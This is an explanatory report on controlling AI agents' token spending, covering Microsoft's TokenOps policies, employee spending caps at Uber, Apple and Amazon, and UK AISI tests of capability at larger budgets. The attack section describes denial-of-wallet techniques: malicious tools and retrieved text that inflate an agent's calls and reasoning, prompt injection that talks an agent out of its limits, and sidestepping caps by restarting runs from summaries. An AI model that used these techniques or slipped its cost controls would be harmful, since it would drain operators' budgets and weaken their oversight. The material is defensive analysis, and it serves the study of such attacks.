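Microsoft derived its ten policies from the cost formula, adding that the number of calls grows when the agent repeats its loop or starts more sub-agents in parallel. The table lists the policies most relevant to runaway runs.

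| Policy | When it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case check | The next call could cost more than the money left | Lowers the call's output limit or halts the run |
| Cost guard | Spending passes about 80% of the budget | Steers once, for example to a cheaper model or a shorter prompt |
| Step limit | The run exceeds a set number of calls | Halts the run |
| Repeated-action check | The same action keeps producing the same result | Adds a correction to the conversation, then halts the run if the repetition continues |
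| Cost budget | Spending reaches the budget | Halts the run |
| Concurrency limit | Too many calls are in progress at once | Queues or refuses new calls |

The other four handle particular kinds of waste. For example, when a tool result is too large, TokenOps stores it and gives the model a reference to it.

Microsoft deliberately caused a runaway run by giving the research agent real web results with some of the text cut off and the prices hidden. The agent could not complete its findings, so it kept searching. At about 80% of the budget, the cost guard switched it to a cheaper model and inserted an instruction to answer from what it had. Later, the worst-case check lowered the next call's output limit because that call could have exceeded the remaining budget. Spending then reached the cap, and TokenOps halted the run and logged the cost budget as the reason.

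With a $2 budget, the cost guard would act at $1.60, leaving $0.40. If the next call's input cost $0.10, the worst-case check would allow 7,500 output tokens at $40 per million. A reasoning model could use all 7,500 on reasoning and exhaust the budget without producing an answer.

Despite steering, this run continued until it hit the cap. Neither the step limit nor the repeated-action check appears in the log. Microsoft says a step limit suits this task badly because the task might take three searches or 30. The repeated-action check looks for the same action with the same result, so an agent can get past it by rewording its search. If no policy detects the loop, the budget determines how much the run wastes.

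Switching to a cheaper model also has a cost, because the new model cannot use the old one's cache. A 100,000-token history that costs 2 cents to read from Claude Fable 5.2's cache would cost 16 cents to process on a model whose input price is a fifth of Fable's. The switch saves money overall if enough work remains, but a run that has used 80% of its budget may be nearly finished.

### The 27 trials

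Microsoft ran 27 trials comparing TokenOps with no cost control. The trials used Browser Use, which lets agents operate a web browser, and MetaGPT, which divides a software project among several agents.

| | No cost control | TokenOps |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $1.839 | $0.388 |
| Mean cost per run | $0.068 | $0.014 |
| Runs that finished under the cap | 18 of 27 | 26 of 27 |

The mean cost fell by 78.9%. Microsoft calls this mean a cost per completed run, but the figures match the total divided by all 27 trials. Dividing by only the runs that finished under the cap gives 10.2 cents without control and 1.5 cents with it, a slightly larger reduction.

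The completion figures are harder to interpret. An uncontrolled run that cost more than the cap counts as a failure even if its result was excellent, so making runs cheaper tends to raise the figures regardless of the quality of the results. Microsoft did not report whether the answers were right. Its policies respond to spending, loops and stalls, and it says that a cost cap does not measure whether an answer is correct.

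The baseline is also unclear. Microsoft's article compares TokenOps with no control, whereas Chawla and Koul's talk gave simple throttling as the baseline for the same rise from 67% to 96%. Neither account compares TokenOps with a plain hard cap or with using the cheaper model from the start, so the cheaper model alone might have produced much of the saving.

Microsoft has not yet published how often TokenOps halts runs that would have succeeded, or how much delay it adds. Uncontrolled runs in the trials cost only 7 cents on average, while the 40-call example in the opening section costs $6.20 with caching. The results may not carry over to long runs on large codebases, which have more history to lose and more opportunity to recover from a bad stretch.

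### What a halt costs

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, measured how a hard cap affects legitimate work. They ran Mistral Small 4 on 24 multi-step tasks with known answers, with a cap of 10 cents per run. The model completed 13 tasks correctly, and the cap cut off nine before they were finished.

They then ran the same tasks with a cap that started at 10 cents and rose to 13 and then 16 cents when software outside the model verified that the agent had reached set milestones in order. The agent's own reports of progress did not count. With this policy, the agent completed 22 tasks correctly, and the cap interrupted none. The average cost rose from 9.9 to 11.3 cents, but if those averages cover all 24 tasks, the cost per correct result fell from about 18 cents to 12.

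The fixed cap was bound to do badly in this test because it was so close to what the tasks normally cost. A 20-cent cap would have lost fewer tasks but risked more spending on each runaway run. The rising cap also needs milestones that software can verify, such as a record retrieved or a test passed, and a research question may have no such milestone until the report is finished.

Step limits can be even blunter. In the same study, a limit of five consecutive tool turns interrupted all 60 workflows of 8 to 12 steps at the sixth turn, although every one would have finished. Steering can also do damage if it shortens the history carelessly. On tasks that depended on earlier tool results, agents succeeded in 2 of 12 cases when the software deleted those results, and in 10 or 11 of 12 when it replaced them with short summaries of the facts.

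When TokenOps halts a run, the money has been spent and the work may be unfinished. Claude may overrun its advisory task budget to avoid stopping partway through an action, but a hard cap doesn't allow that. An operator who notices in time can save the work by resuming the run. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends slowing agents down as a daily budget runs low and reserving cutoffs for individual runaway sessions.

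### Why the checks run outside the model

TokenOps enforces its limit with fixed rules and no model, because Microsoft argues that an agent should not decide whether to stop itself. Experiments by Lin and colleagues support this, since the agents they tested usually predicted failure only when most of the budget was gone. AWS adds a security reason, that text in a prompt might persuade an agent to ignore a limit it controls. Microsoft compares its design to CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads) that also surrounds the model with fixed rules. Fixed rules also make a halt easy to explain, because the log names the policy and the call.

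Some steering still depends on the model following instructions. An agent told to answer from what it has may keep searching. Switching to a cheaper model, lowering the output limit or halting the run takes effect even if the agent does not follow instructions.

Fixed rules don't account for how much a run is worth. A cost guard treats an agent that is one call from the answer the same as one that is making no progress. Microsoft would like budgets to grow with the value of the result, using signals such as a passed test or a resolved support ticket, but it hasn't built this. Judging correctness would take another model, which adds cost and could be wrong.

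### Deliberate cost attacks

Someone can also make a run expensive on purpose. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of security risks, calls this weakness "unbounded consumption". Its *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* defines the term as letting users run a model excessively and without control, which can exhaust the owner's money or make the service unavailable. An attack meant to exhaust the money is often called denial of wallet. OWASP moved the risk from tenth to sixth place in its August 2026 list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

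The new OWASP list puts more weight on attackers' ability to set off expensive computation for almost nothing. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's summary, OWASP now considers limiting the number of requests insufficient, because reasoning models and chains of tool calls multiply the cost of a single request. OWASP asks for limits on tokens and spending and for circuit breakers on agents, which is close to what TokenOps does.

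Researchers have demonstrated attacks that inflate both an agent's reasoning and its tool calls. *ReasoningBomb* (2026) reviews several kinds of text that make reasoning models think far longer than a question requires, some of it placed in documents that the model retrieves. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) showed that a malicious tool can keep an agent making long calls, and raised the cost of a query by up to 658 times. A limit on each call's output does little against this attack.

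Zhang and colleagues studied malicious tools whose results stay in the agent's history, so the vendor charges for them again on every later call. Of 69 attack sessions with known prices, 51 cost more than 10 cents, and the most expensive cost $3.40. The most expensive of nine ordinary sessions cost 2.5 cents. In those sessions, a 10-cent limit would have cut off most attacks and no ordinary use. But the same limit cut off nine of the 24 legitimate tasks, so a company would have to set it separately for each kind of work.

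Their defence checks prompt size, prompt growth, the number of tool calls and the total cost before each new call. It stopped all 41 recorded multi-turn attacks. The growth check usually acted first, by the second or third turn, and at its moderate setting it wrongly stopped 2 of 1,050 ordinary runs. The recorded attacks could not adapt to the defence, so the researchers also built seven test sequences, most of them designed to stay below the growth check's limit. The defence stopped all seven, and none cost more than 10.5 cents.

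With a limit on each run, an attacker who uses up the budget still prevents that task from finishing, but other runs on the same key continue. An attacker who can start many runs gets a new budget each time, so a company also needs limits on each user.

### How many companies can stop a runaway agent

Plumb (2026) reported in August, in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, that 21% of the 107 enterprises in a VentureBeat survey relied only on monitoring after the fact and could not stop an agent's spending in real time. Another 30% used caps or throttling built into their agent platform, and 25% had built their own gateway. Company size made little difference, with 18% of companies with at least 10,000 employees relying on monitoring alone, compared with 23% of smaller ones.

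The remaining quarter relied on routing work to low-cost models. Microsoft points out that routing lowers the expected bill but doesn't cap what a runaway agent can spend. The shares add up to about 100%, which suggests that each company named one main method, so some of those that route may also have caps. If none did, the share unable to stop a runaway agent would be closer to half. The sample is small (21% is about 22 companies), and the respondents were already building with agent platforms, so the figure does not describe companies in general.

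## Spending caps on employees at Uber, Apple and other firms

A cost limit on each run restricts what a faulty agent can spend, but it doesn't cap the total when thousands of employees each start a reasonable number of runs. In 2026, several large companies found that this ordinary use had exceeded their AI budgets, and they began to cap what each employee could spend.

### Uber's budget and its cap

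Uber encouraged its staff to use AI coding tools, particularly Claude Code, as much as possible. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* that the company ranked its software engineers by usage on internal leaderboards. In April, its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said Uber had already used up its AI budget for the year. "I'm back to the drawing board," he said in The Information's *Uber CTO Shows How Claude Code Can Blow Up AI Budgets*. Most reports say the money lasted four months, though a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times says it was gone by March.

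The programmer Simon Willison (2026) doesn't find Uber's budget overrun surprising. In *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, he points out that Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become. Large companies also pay for each token. Willison pays $100 a month to each of two vendors for usage worth about $1,000, but the vendors no longer offer such plans to companies of Uber's size.

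Uber then capped spending on coding agents at $1,500 per employee, per month and per tool. Lung (2026) first reported the limits in *Uber caps staff use of AI coding tools after blowing its budget*, for Bloomberg on 2 June. An engineer who used both Claude Code and Cursor could spend up to $3,000 a month. Employees could follow their spending on a dashboard and ask for permission to exceed the cap. Willison calculated that reaching the cap on two tools would come to $36,000 a year, about 11% of the median pay of an Uber software engineer in the United States.

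By late August, Uber was describing a softer system, which Medisetty (2026), in *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale*, says was meant to avoid strict caps. Each employee now has one spending tier for all interactive coding tools and gets alerts at 50%, 80% and 100% of the expected amount. A manager must approve a move to a higher tier. The shared tier removes a flaw in the original cap, which let engineers who reached the limit on one tool continue in another at the company's expense.

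Uber's weekly agent requests grew 9.4-fold between February and August, while its total AI spending stayed roughly stable from April. Naga said this was "not because we've restricted access" but because Uber had treated efficiency as an engineering problem. Uber gave sub-agents a cheaper model, displayed the running cost in the engineer's terminal and set the default effort to medium. Anthropic had dropped that same default in Claude Code after complaints. These changes probably explain much of the saving. But Uber also introduced its caps in the months before June, around the time its spending levelled off, and a limit can make people more careful before they reach it. Uber has not published figures that separate the two effects.

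### What companies spend per employee

Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, tracks AI payments by more than 70,000 American businesses. The table shows monthly AI spending per employee from two Ramp publications, *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (June 2026) and *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (November 2026).

| Businesses, ranked by AI spending per employee | June update | November update |
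|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | $7,449 | about $10,200 |
| Top 10% | $611 | $801 |
| Median | $11.38 | $16.32 |

Part of the rise for the top 1% comes from Ramp adding more AI vendors to its estimates in the meantime and revising that group's figures upwards. The figures also include AI that a company buys for purposes such as customer service, so they are not directly comparable with a cap on coding tools. Still, the gap between the groups is very large. A limit of $1,500 per employee would make no difference to the median business, and Ramp estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses.

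Growth in spending slowed in the autumn even though companies used more tokens. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* found almost no growth in token spending in August and September, and attributed this mainly to lower prices for the most advanced models. In October, the average price per million tokens fell 21% and total AI spending rose 1.65%. If both figures cover the same purchases, businesses bought about 29% more tokens than in September.

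Falling prices loosen a cap set in dollars. After a 21% price drop, $1,500 buys 27% more tokens, so a company that wants to keep the same limit on token use has to lower the cap, while one concerned only with its bill can leave it unchanged.

### Apple's daily limit and other designs

In October, Apple cut the daily AI spending cap for some engineers from $300 to $200, Gurman reported in Bloomberg's *Apple lowers internal AI usage budgets in move to reduce spending*, citing people with knowledge of the change. Apple planned to go as low as $100 for some engineering teams. Many groups outside engineering already had a $100 cap, and Apple had considered $25 for some of them. Apple declined to comment. Some employees said few people had used the full $300, so the cut may not save much.

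Apple's $200 daily cap comes to $4,200 over 21 working days, nearly three times Uber's original monthly cap of $1,500 on one tool. But the daily cap restricts large jobs more. An Apple engineer would need an exemption for a single $250 run, whereas an Uber engineer could have started six in a month. The daily cap also contains mistakes better, since an agent stuck in a loop could spend $200 in a day at Apple but the whole $1,500 at Uber.

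Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping* describes some of the gentler spending caps that advertising agencies have tried. Domino Data Lab, a software company, lets its staff approve their own increases, according to IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills*.

| Company | Limit | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, June | $1,500 a month per employee and coding tool | The employee asks for permission |
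| Apple | $200 a day for some engineers | Senior leaders can grant an exemption |
| PMG, a media agency | $50 a day per employee | After repeated cases, a larger budget or advice on cheaper models |
| Brainlabs, a marketing agency | A spending tier per employee | The department head reviews the work and may raise the tier |
| Domino Data Lab | A monthly token budget per team and employee | The employee can approve an increase |

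Other firms set budgets for teams rather than individuals. Palo Alto Networks, a security company where more than 6,000 engineers use AI coding tools every day, told Financial Express that individual quotas risk "stifling the very innovation we're trying to unlock". A team budget lets a heavy user draw on what colleagues leave unused, though one person can also use up everyone's share.

### How many runs fit under $1,500

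The effect of a cap depends on how much each run costs. A sample screen from Uber's cost dashboard shows 433 sessions for $4,162, or about $9.61 each. The table adds a cheaper case and a much more expensive one.

| Cost per run | Runs per month under Uber's cap for one tool | Runs per working day |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 300 | 14 |
| $9.61 | 156 | 7 |
| $100 | 15 | 0.7 |

At $5 a run, few engineers would reach the cap, because it allows 14 runs a day and they would struggle to check that many results. At $100 a run, the cap allows 15 runs a month, so they have to choose their tasks. The median pay that Willison cites, $330,000 a year, is about $165 an hour, so a $100 run pays for itself if it saves 36 minutes of an engineer's time. A sixteenth run that saved half a day would be worth far more than its price, but the cap blocks it unless someone grants an exception.

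The cap also favours cheaper models, sometimes wrongly. For example, a cheaper model might attempt a task for $20 but succeed only 50% of the time, compared with 80% for the expensive one, which matters if the engineer loses an hour to each failure.

| | Expensive model | Cheaper model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per run | $100 | $20 |
| Tokens per successful task | $125 | $40 |
| Engineer's time lost per successful task | $41 | $165 |
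| Total cost per successful task | $166 | $205 |
| Successful tasks under the cap | 12 | 37 |

The cheaper model completes three times as many tasks within the cap but costs the company $39 more per task once salaries are included. The cap counts only tokens, so it misses this difference. When failures take little time to handle, such as when an automated test catches them immediately, the cheaper model costs the company much less overall, and the cap encourages engineers to use it.

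### The case for caps

A cap sets a maximum on an otherwise open-ended bill. Under Uber's original limits, a company with 1,000 engineers using two tools each would spend at most $3 million a month, before exceptions. A finance department can plan for that amount, even if most engineers spend far less.

Caps also make employees consider whether a task needs AI. Jonathan Whiteside, an executive at the agency Dept, which caps its teams' AI spending, told Digiday that people "become very creative" when they have only $10 to $30 a day. The agency Roast found that its individual limits stopped some staff from using AI for repetitive tasks that ordinary software might do better. But these are managers' impressions of their own policies, and nobody has compared the output of similar teams with and without a cap.

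When an employee asks to spend more, someone who can look at the work gets involved. PMG's Dillon Larberg calls this "a human in the loop moment". Brainlabs goes furthest, with the department head reviewing the employee's output before raising the tier. Such reviews are worthwhile only for lasting increases, because half an hour with a manager costs about $165 if both people earn the rate above, which is more than a single $100 run.

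### The case against caps

A single limit applies regardless of how much the work is worth. Domino Data Lab tries to avoid this by basing each person's budget on the value it expects them to add, but companies find that value hard to measure. In May, Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said it was very hard to link the company's AI usage figures to useful new features for customers. Uber had precise token counts, but without knowing what the tokens had achieved, it had little basis for deciding whether $1,500 was too much or too little.

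Caps affect heavy users most, and those users may be the most productive people or the most wasteful. In March, the agents in Ben Vanik's audit of Claude Code used tokens worth 28 times Uber's monthly cap for one tool. That cap would have prevented nearly all of the work, regardless of its quality.

Individual caps also make employees responsible for spending that an agent's design largely determines. Medisetty's team ran the same database query through an agent in two ways. When the model handled each step itself and read the raw results, a query returning 50 rows of a wide table used 1.43 million tokens. When the model wrote a script that did the work and returned a summary, it used 900 tokens. At Claude Fable 5.2's input price, the first version would cost as much as $11.45 without caching, more than the average session on Uber's sample dashboard. Few engineers would expect that, and those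 who didn't would lose part of their allowance to a badly connected tool.

The mismatch grows as more agents start automatically. At Uber, automated agents review code, repair failed tests and investigate alerts. Uber gives them separate spending tiers and tracks their cost per result, such as per code review or per change that engineers accept. Ramp forbids its staff to use the most advanced models for certain recurring overnight jobs, such as preparing a daily news briefing. Neither approach replaces a cost limit on each run like the one in Microsoft's TokenOps, because a monthly allowance stops a runaway agent only once the allowance is gone.

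### When token use becomes a target

Amazon's problem was wasteful use of AI, rather than a cap that discouraged good work. It wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and began tracking their token use on internal leaderboards early in 2026. According to Financial Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, some employees had agents do unnecessary tasks to use more tokens, a practice known as tokenmaxxing. Amazon said the figures did not count in performance reviews, but one employee said managers looked at them anyway. Mediaweek reports that another employee told 404 Media they had inflated their use after a review criticised them for using too little AI.

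In May, Amazon shut down KiroRank, a ranking that a group of employees had built to promote AI use. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, said it was introduced with "good intentions" but led to extra costs, according to heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*. Meta also scrapped its leaderboard, which had given top users titles such as "Token Legend".

Ranking employees by token use rewards waste. An engineer who solves a problem with one short run ranks below one who fails at it ten times, and someone who leaves an agent running all night with no useful result can outrank both. Once people try to raise their token counts, managers can also no longer use the ranking to identify who has found good uses for AI.

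Amazon has not capped its employees' token use, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon discourages employees from ‘tokenmaxxing’ as AI usage drives up costs*. In engineering guidelines published on 27 October, the company instead tells managers to judge teams by long-term outcomes and to treat usage figures with care. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive* adds that managers should look at the teams that use AI most and least, and check whether it is helping them deliver better work. Amazon considers it a finding rather than a failure when an engineer learns that AI does not help with a task.

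Employees can also come to treat an allowance as a target. If a company lowers its caps because staff leave money unspent, as some Apple employees' accounts suggest, staff have a reason to spend it. Uber's alerts compare spending with an expected amount, which some engineers could read as the amount they should use. A company can reduce this risk by keeping individual totals out of performance reviews and not treating low spending as a sign that someone is falling behind.

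## The UK AI Security Institute's tests at larger token budgets

Uber and Apple cap tokens to control their bills, but a cap also changes what an agent can do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has measured this effect. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, plots an agent's success rate against the compute it is allowed to use, as a capability curve. If the curve is still rising where a test stops, the score is a lower bound on what the agent can do.

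Larger token budgets used to matter little, because older models wasted most of the extra tokens. They lost track of their progress, failed to recover from mistakes and planned badly over long stretches. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, reported that models released since about November 2025 made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

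### How AISI drew the curves

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 OpenAI and Anthropic models on seven sets of tasks covering cybersecurity, software, mathematics, academic subjects and health. The token limit for each attempt ranged from 5 million to 100 million, depending on the set. When an attempt's history grew past 130,000 tokens, the agent program replaced older turns with a summary, so the attempt could continue far beyond what a model can read at once.

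The budget included input, output and reasoning tokens, so it was closer to the billed total than to the countdown in Claude's task budgets. In the main experiment, a single call could use at most 16,000 reasoning tokens, regardless of the total budget. A larger budget therefore let the agent take more steps without letting it reason longer at each one.

The researchers let every attempt continue up to the cap, noted the token count at which it first succeeded, and used those counts to calculate the success rate at any smaller budget, so they did not need separate runs for each one. Suppose an agent tries a task five times, succeeding after 2, 6, 9 and 30 million tokens and failing once. Its success rate is 20% at a budget of 5 million tokens, 60% at 10 million and 80% at 50 million.

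This method treats the first 10 million tokens of a long attempt as a complete attempt capped at 10 million. That is reasonable if the agent works the same way under any cap, but an agent that sees a token countdown might hurry or skip checks, so its curve could look different.

### What the extra tokens bought

About 8% of AISI's cyber tasks were solvable only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some took up to 50 million. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. At that rate, about 5.4 points per doubling, reaching 55% would take a budget of 1.25 billion tokens.

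Raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens improved results by about 25% on two sets of software tasks. The gain was about 22% on mathematics and academic questions, though the budget for the academic set was capped at 5 million. These are probably relative gains, because the average gains in the technical paper are too small for them to be percentage points. If so, a model that solved 52% of the software tasks at 1 million tokens would solve 65% at 10 million.

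The technical paper also compares AISI's caps with the budgets that other published tests usually allow.

| Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | AISI's cap (tokens) | Average gain beyond the usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
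| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

Where the usual budget is a range, the last column starts from its upper end. Most of the 25% gain on software therefore occurs within budgets that some evaluators already allow. The gains on mathematics were measured on only 12 problems and varied greatly between models.

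On the health tasks, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. A model giving medical advice cannot check its answers this way. Letting it submit several answers raised its best score by about 14 points, but a patient would not know which answer was best.

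Newer models usually gained more from a large budget than older ones, mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently. But on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set, newer models did worse than their predecessors. A developer who replaces a model should therefore test the new one on the tasks that matter, even if its average score is higher.

### One long attempt or several short ones

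An agent can spend a budget serially, on one long attempt, or in parallel, on several shorter ones. McFadyen and colleagues used their recorded attempts to compare one attempt at the full cap with ten attempts, each capped at a tenth of that. They counted the ten as a success if any of them succeeded.

| Tasks | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total budget at which ten do better |
|---|---|---|---|
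| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

Short attempts help most on questions that a model can answer without tools. Tasks that involve files or a command line take many tokens before a model makes progress, so ten attempts are worthwhile only when each has several hundred thousand tokens or more. The comparison also overstates the benefit of short attempts, because it leaves out the work of finding the successful one. A test suite can do that for code, but there is no comparable check for medical advice.

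In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues explain why many short attempts cannot replace a long one. Successful attempts at a given task use similar numbers of tokens. If a task takes about 8 million tokens, ten attempts at 1 million each will almost certainly all fail, while one attempt at 10 million may succeed. The success rate on each task rises rather suddenly as the token budget grows, and combining many tasks that rise at different budgets produces a smooth curve.

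The newest models also gained the least from short attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with a single long one.

### Why a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks

AISI compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it. It covered 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities. The two followed a power law, meaning that each doubling of the human time multiplied the tokens by the same factor.

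AISI puts the exponent at roughly 0.7 to 1.0 but does not specify which quantity it applies to. Its examples are thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. They fit only if tokens grow at least as fast as human time, which means an exponent p between 1 and about 1.4 (1 divided by 0.7) in this formula:

tokens = 30 million × (hours / 20)^p

The constants come from The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

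The table below takes its price from a more recent AISI test. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a typical successful attack by GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, or about $2.30 per million. This is far below the model's list price of $8 per million new input tokens, presumably because most of the tokens were cached history.

| Human time | Tokens if p = 1 | Cost | Tokens if p = 1.4 | Cost |
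|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.5 million | $3.45 | 0.45 million | $1.04 |
| 8 hours | 12 million | $28 | 8.3 million | $19 |
| 20 hours | 30 million | $69 | 30 million | $69 |
| 40 hours | 60 million | $138 | 79 million | $182 |
| 160 hours | 240 million | $552 | 551 million | $1,270 |

Under a cap of 2.5 million tokens, which cost $5.75 at this price, an agent can finish tasks of up to about 1.7 hours if p is 1, or 3.4 hours if p is 1.4. It runs out of tokens on longer tasks, so the test records them as failures even if the agent could have finished them with more tokens.

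The formula is a rough guide. At AISI's figure of billions of tokens, a week's work would cost at least $2,300, far more than the table's 40-hour row. In the other direction, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved all six of its cyber tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, within 2.5 million tokens each.

The link between how long a task takes a person and how many tokens a model uses is also weaker within a narrow range of tasks. In the software repairs studied by Bai and colleagues, 6.7% of the tasks that experts rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. Nearly all the repairs in that study take a person between a few minutes and a few hours. AISI's comparison runs from very short tasks to very long ones, which makes a broad trend easier to see.

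Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why agents' budgets are growing. Agents may be doing larger jobs or using more compute for a job of the same size. The table covers only larger jobs, for which the agent stays cheap. The median Uber engineer earns $165 an hour, so 20 hours of human work cost $3,300. The agent's attempt costs $69, though it may fail.

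*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gave four coding agents 100 million tokens for each of 14 open-ended problems. It found that as the agents kept working on the same problem, their progress slowed to about the rate expected from independent fresh attempts, while human experts kept improving faster. METR (2026) similarly assumes that agents' progress flattens sooner than people's when it compares what each achieves for a given expenditure.

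### Time horizons at two budgets

A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. AISI estimates it from success rates across its narrow cyber tasks, which involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in self-contained systems. The first two rows of the table come from AISI, and the last from The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*.

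| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent model's horizon | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |
| Horizon at the frontier | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |
| Time for the frontier horizon to double | 67 to 91 days | 40 to 50 days |

AISI describes the trend over the past year as about 60% steeper at the larger budget. Over six months, a horizon that doubles every 45 days grows about 16-fold, while one that doubles every 79 days grows about 5-fold. If the faster trend holds, a government that planned its cyber defences around the slower one would have much less time than it expected.

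The 14-hour figure is uncertain. In May, the longest task in the set was 12 hours, and AISI had timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest. AISI also said in May that without the 2.5-million-token cap, the newest models succeeded too often to calculate a horizon. An estimate at 50 million tokens therefore depends heavily on how AISI extrapolates. The near-perfect scores on long tasks are also hard to reconcile with a frontier horizon of only two hours at the smaller budget, although failures on shorter tasks could lower that horizon.

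The evidence that larger token budgets raise measured cyber capability is stronger than the evidence for how much they raise it. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports that Lyptus Research found GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon for cyberattacks rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the budget went from 2 to 10 million tokens. Lyptus measured that horizon at a 50% success rate, so its figures are not directly comparable with AISI's.

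### What a safety test at one budget covers

A safety test measures a model at a particular token budget. If a laboratory tests a model at 2 million tokens and then sells access with a limit ten times higher, or no limit, the test result no longer applies to what customers can use. The rise from 5% to 30% in AISI's example could take a model past a threshold at which a laboratory would add safeguards.

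A deployer who caps runs at the tested budget can rely on the test only if users cannot get around the cap. Someone whose run stops at 2 million tokens can ask for a summary and paste it into a new run, much as AISI's own program did when the history grew too long. To prevent this, the deployer would need a hard cap that covers each person's total use of the model, as a monthly allowance does.

AISI's newest cyber test, Zero Energy, simulates a company network with modern protections and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in every completed run. The median run used 73.1 million tokens, so at least half of those runs would have failed under a cap of 50 million. The test had no human defenders, and AISI had switched off the model's safeguards.

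*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found gains of up to 59% from raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens. The person running the agent needed no special technical knowledge to get these gains.

Developers cannot cap the token use of open-weight models because users run the models themselves. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model it had tested by July, matched Claude Opus 4.5 on AISI's simulated networks seven months after Opus 4.5 came out. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. At these prices, the token budget hardly limits an attacker, so a test needs a large budget to be informative.

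Some laboratories now publish results at several budgets. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports web research scores at limits from 1 to 10 million tokens per question. Scores on the most complex questions rose meaningfully as the limit increased. McFadyen and colleagues also cite Meta's safety report on its Muse Spark model as evidence that extra compute helps with cyber tasks.

The full evaluation that Jorgensen and colleagues describe has five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run. At the average of about $10 a run that AISI reported in March, those 535 runs would cost around $5,350 per model. Jorgensen and colleagues could tell successive generations of models apart from 20 runs limited to 1 million tokens, but could not easily predict which new tasks a new model would solve. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) presents a tool that continues testing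 where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough.

### Rules based on training compute

Several laws identify the most powerful models by the compute used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. California's law on advanced AI uses 10²⁶, as did a since-rescinded US executive order. These rules work because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable.

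Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that this link is weakening. If more inference compute makes a model more capable, a model below the line can perform like one above it. Ord's example is a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference compute and reaches the level of a model trained with 10²⁷. Most users could not afford that, but someone with a few very important tasks could, and a few tasks may be enough to do serious harm.

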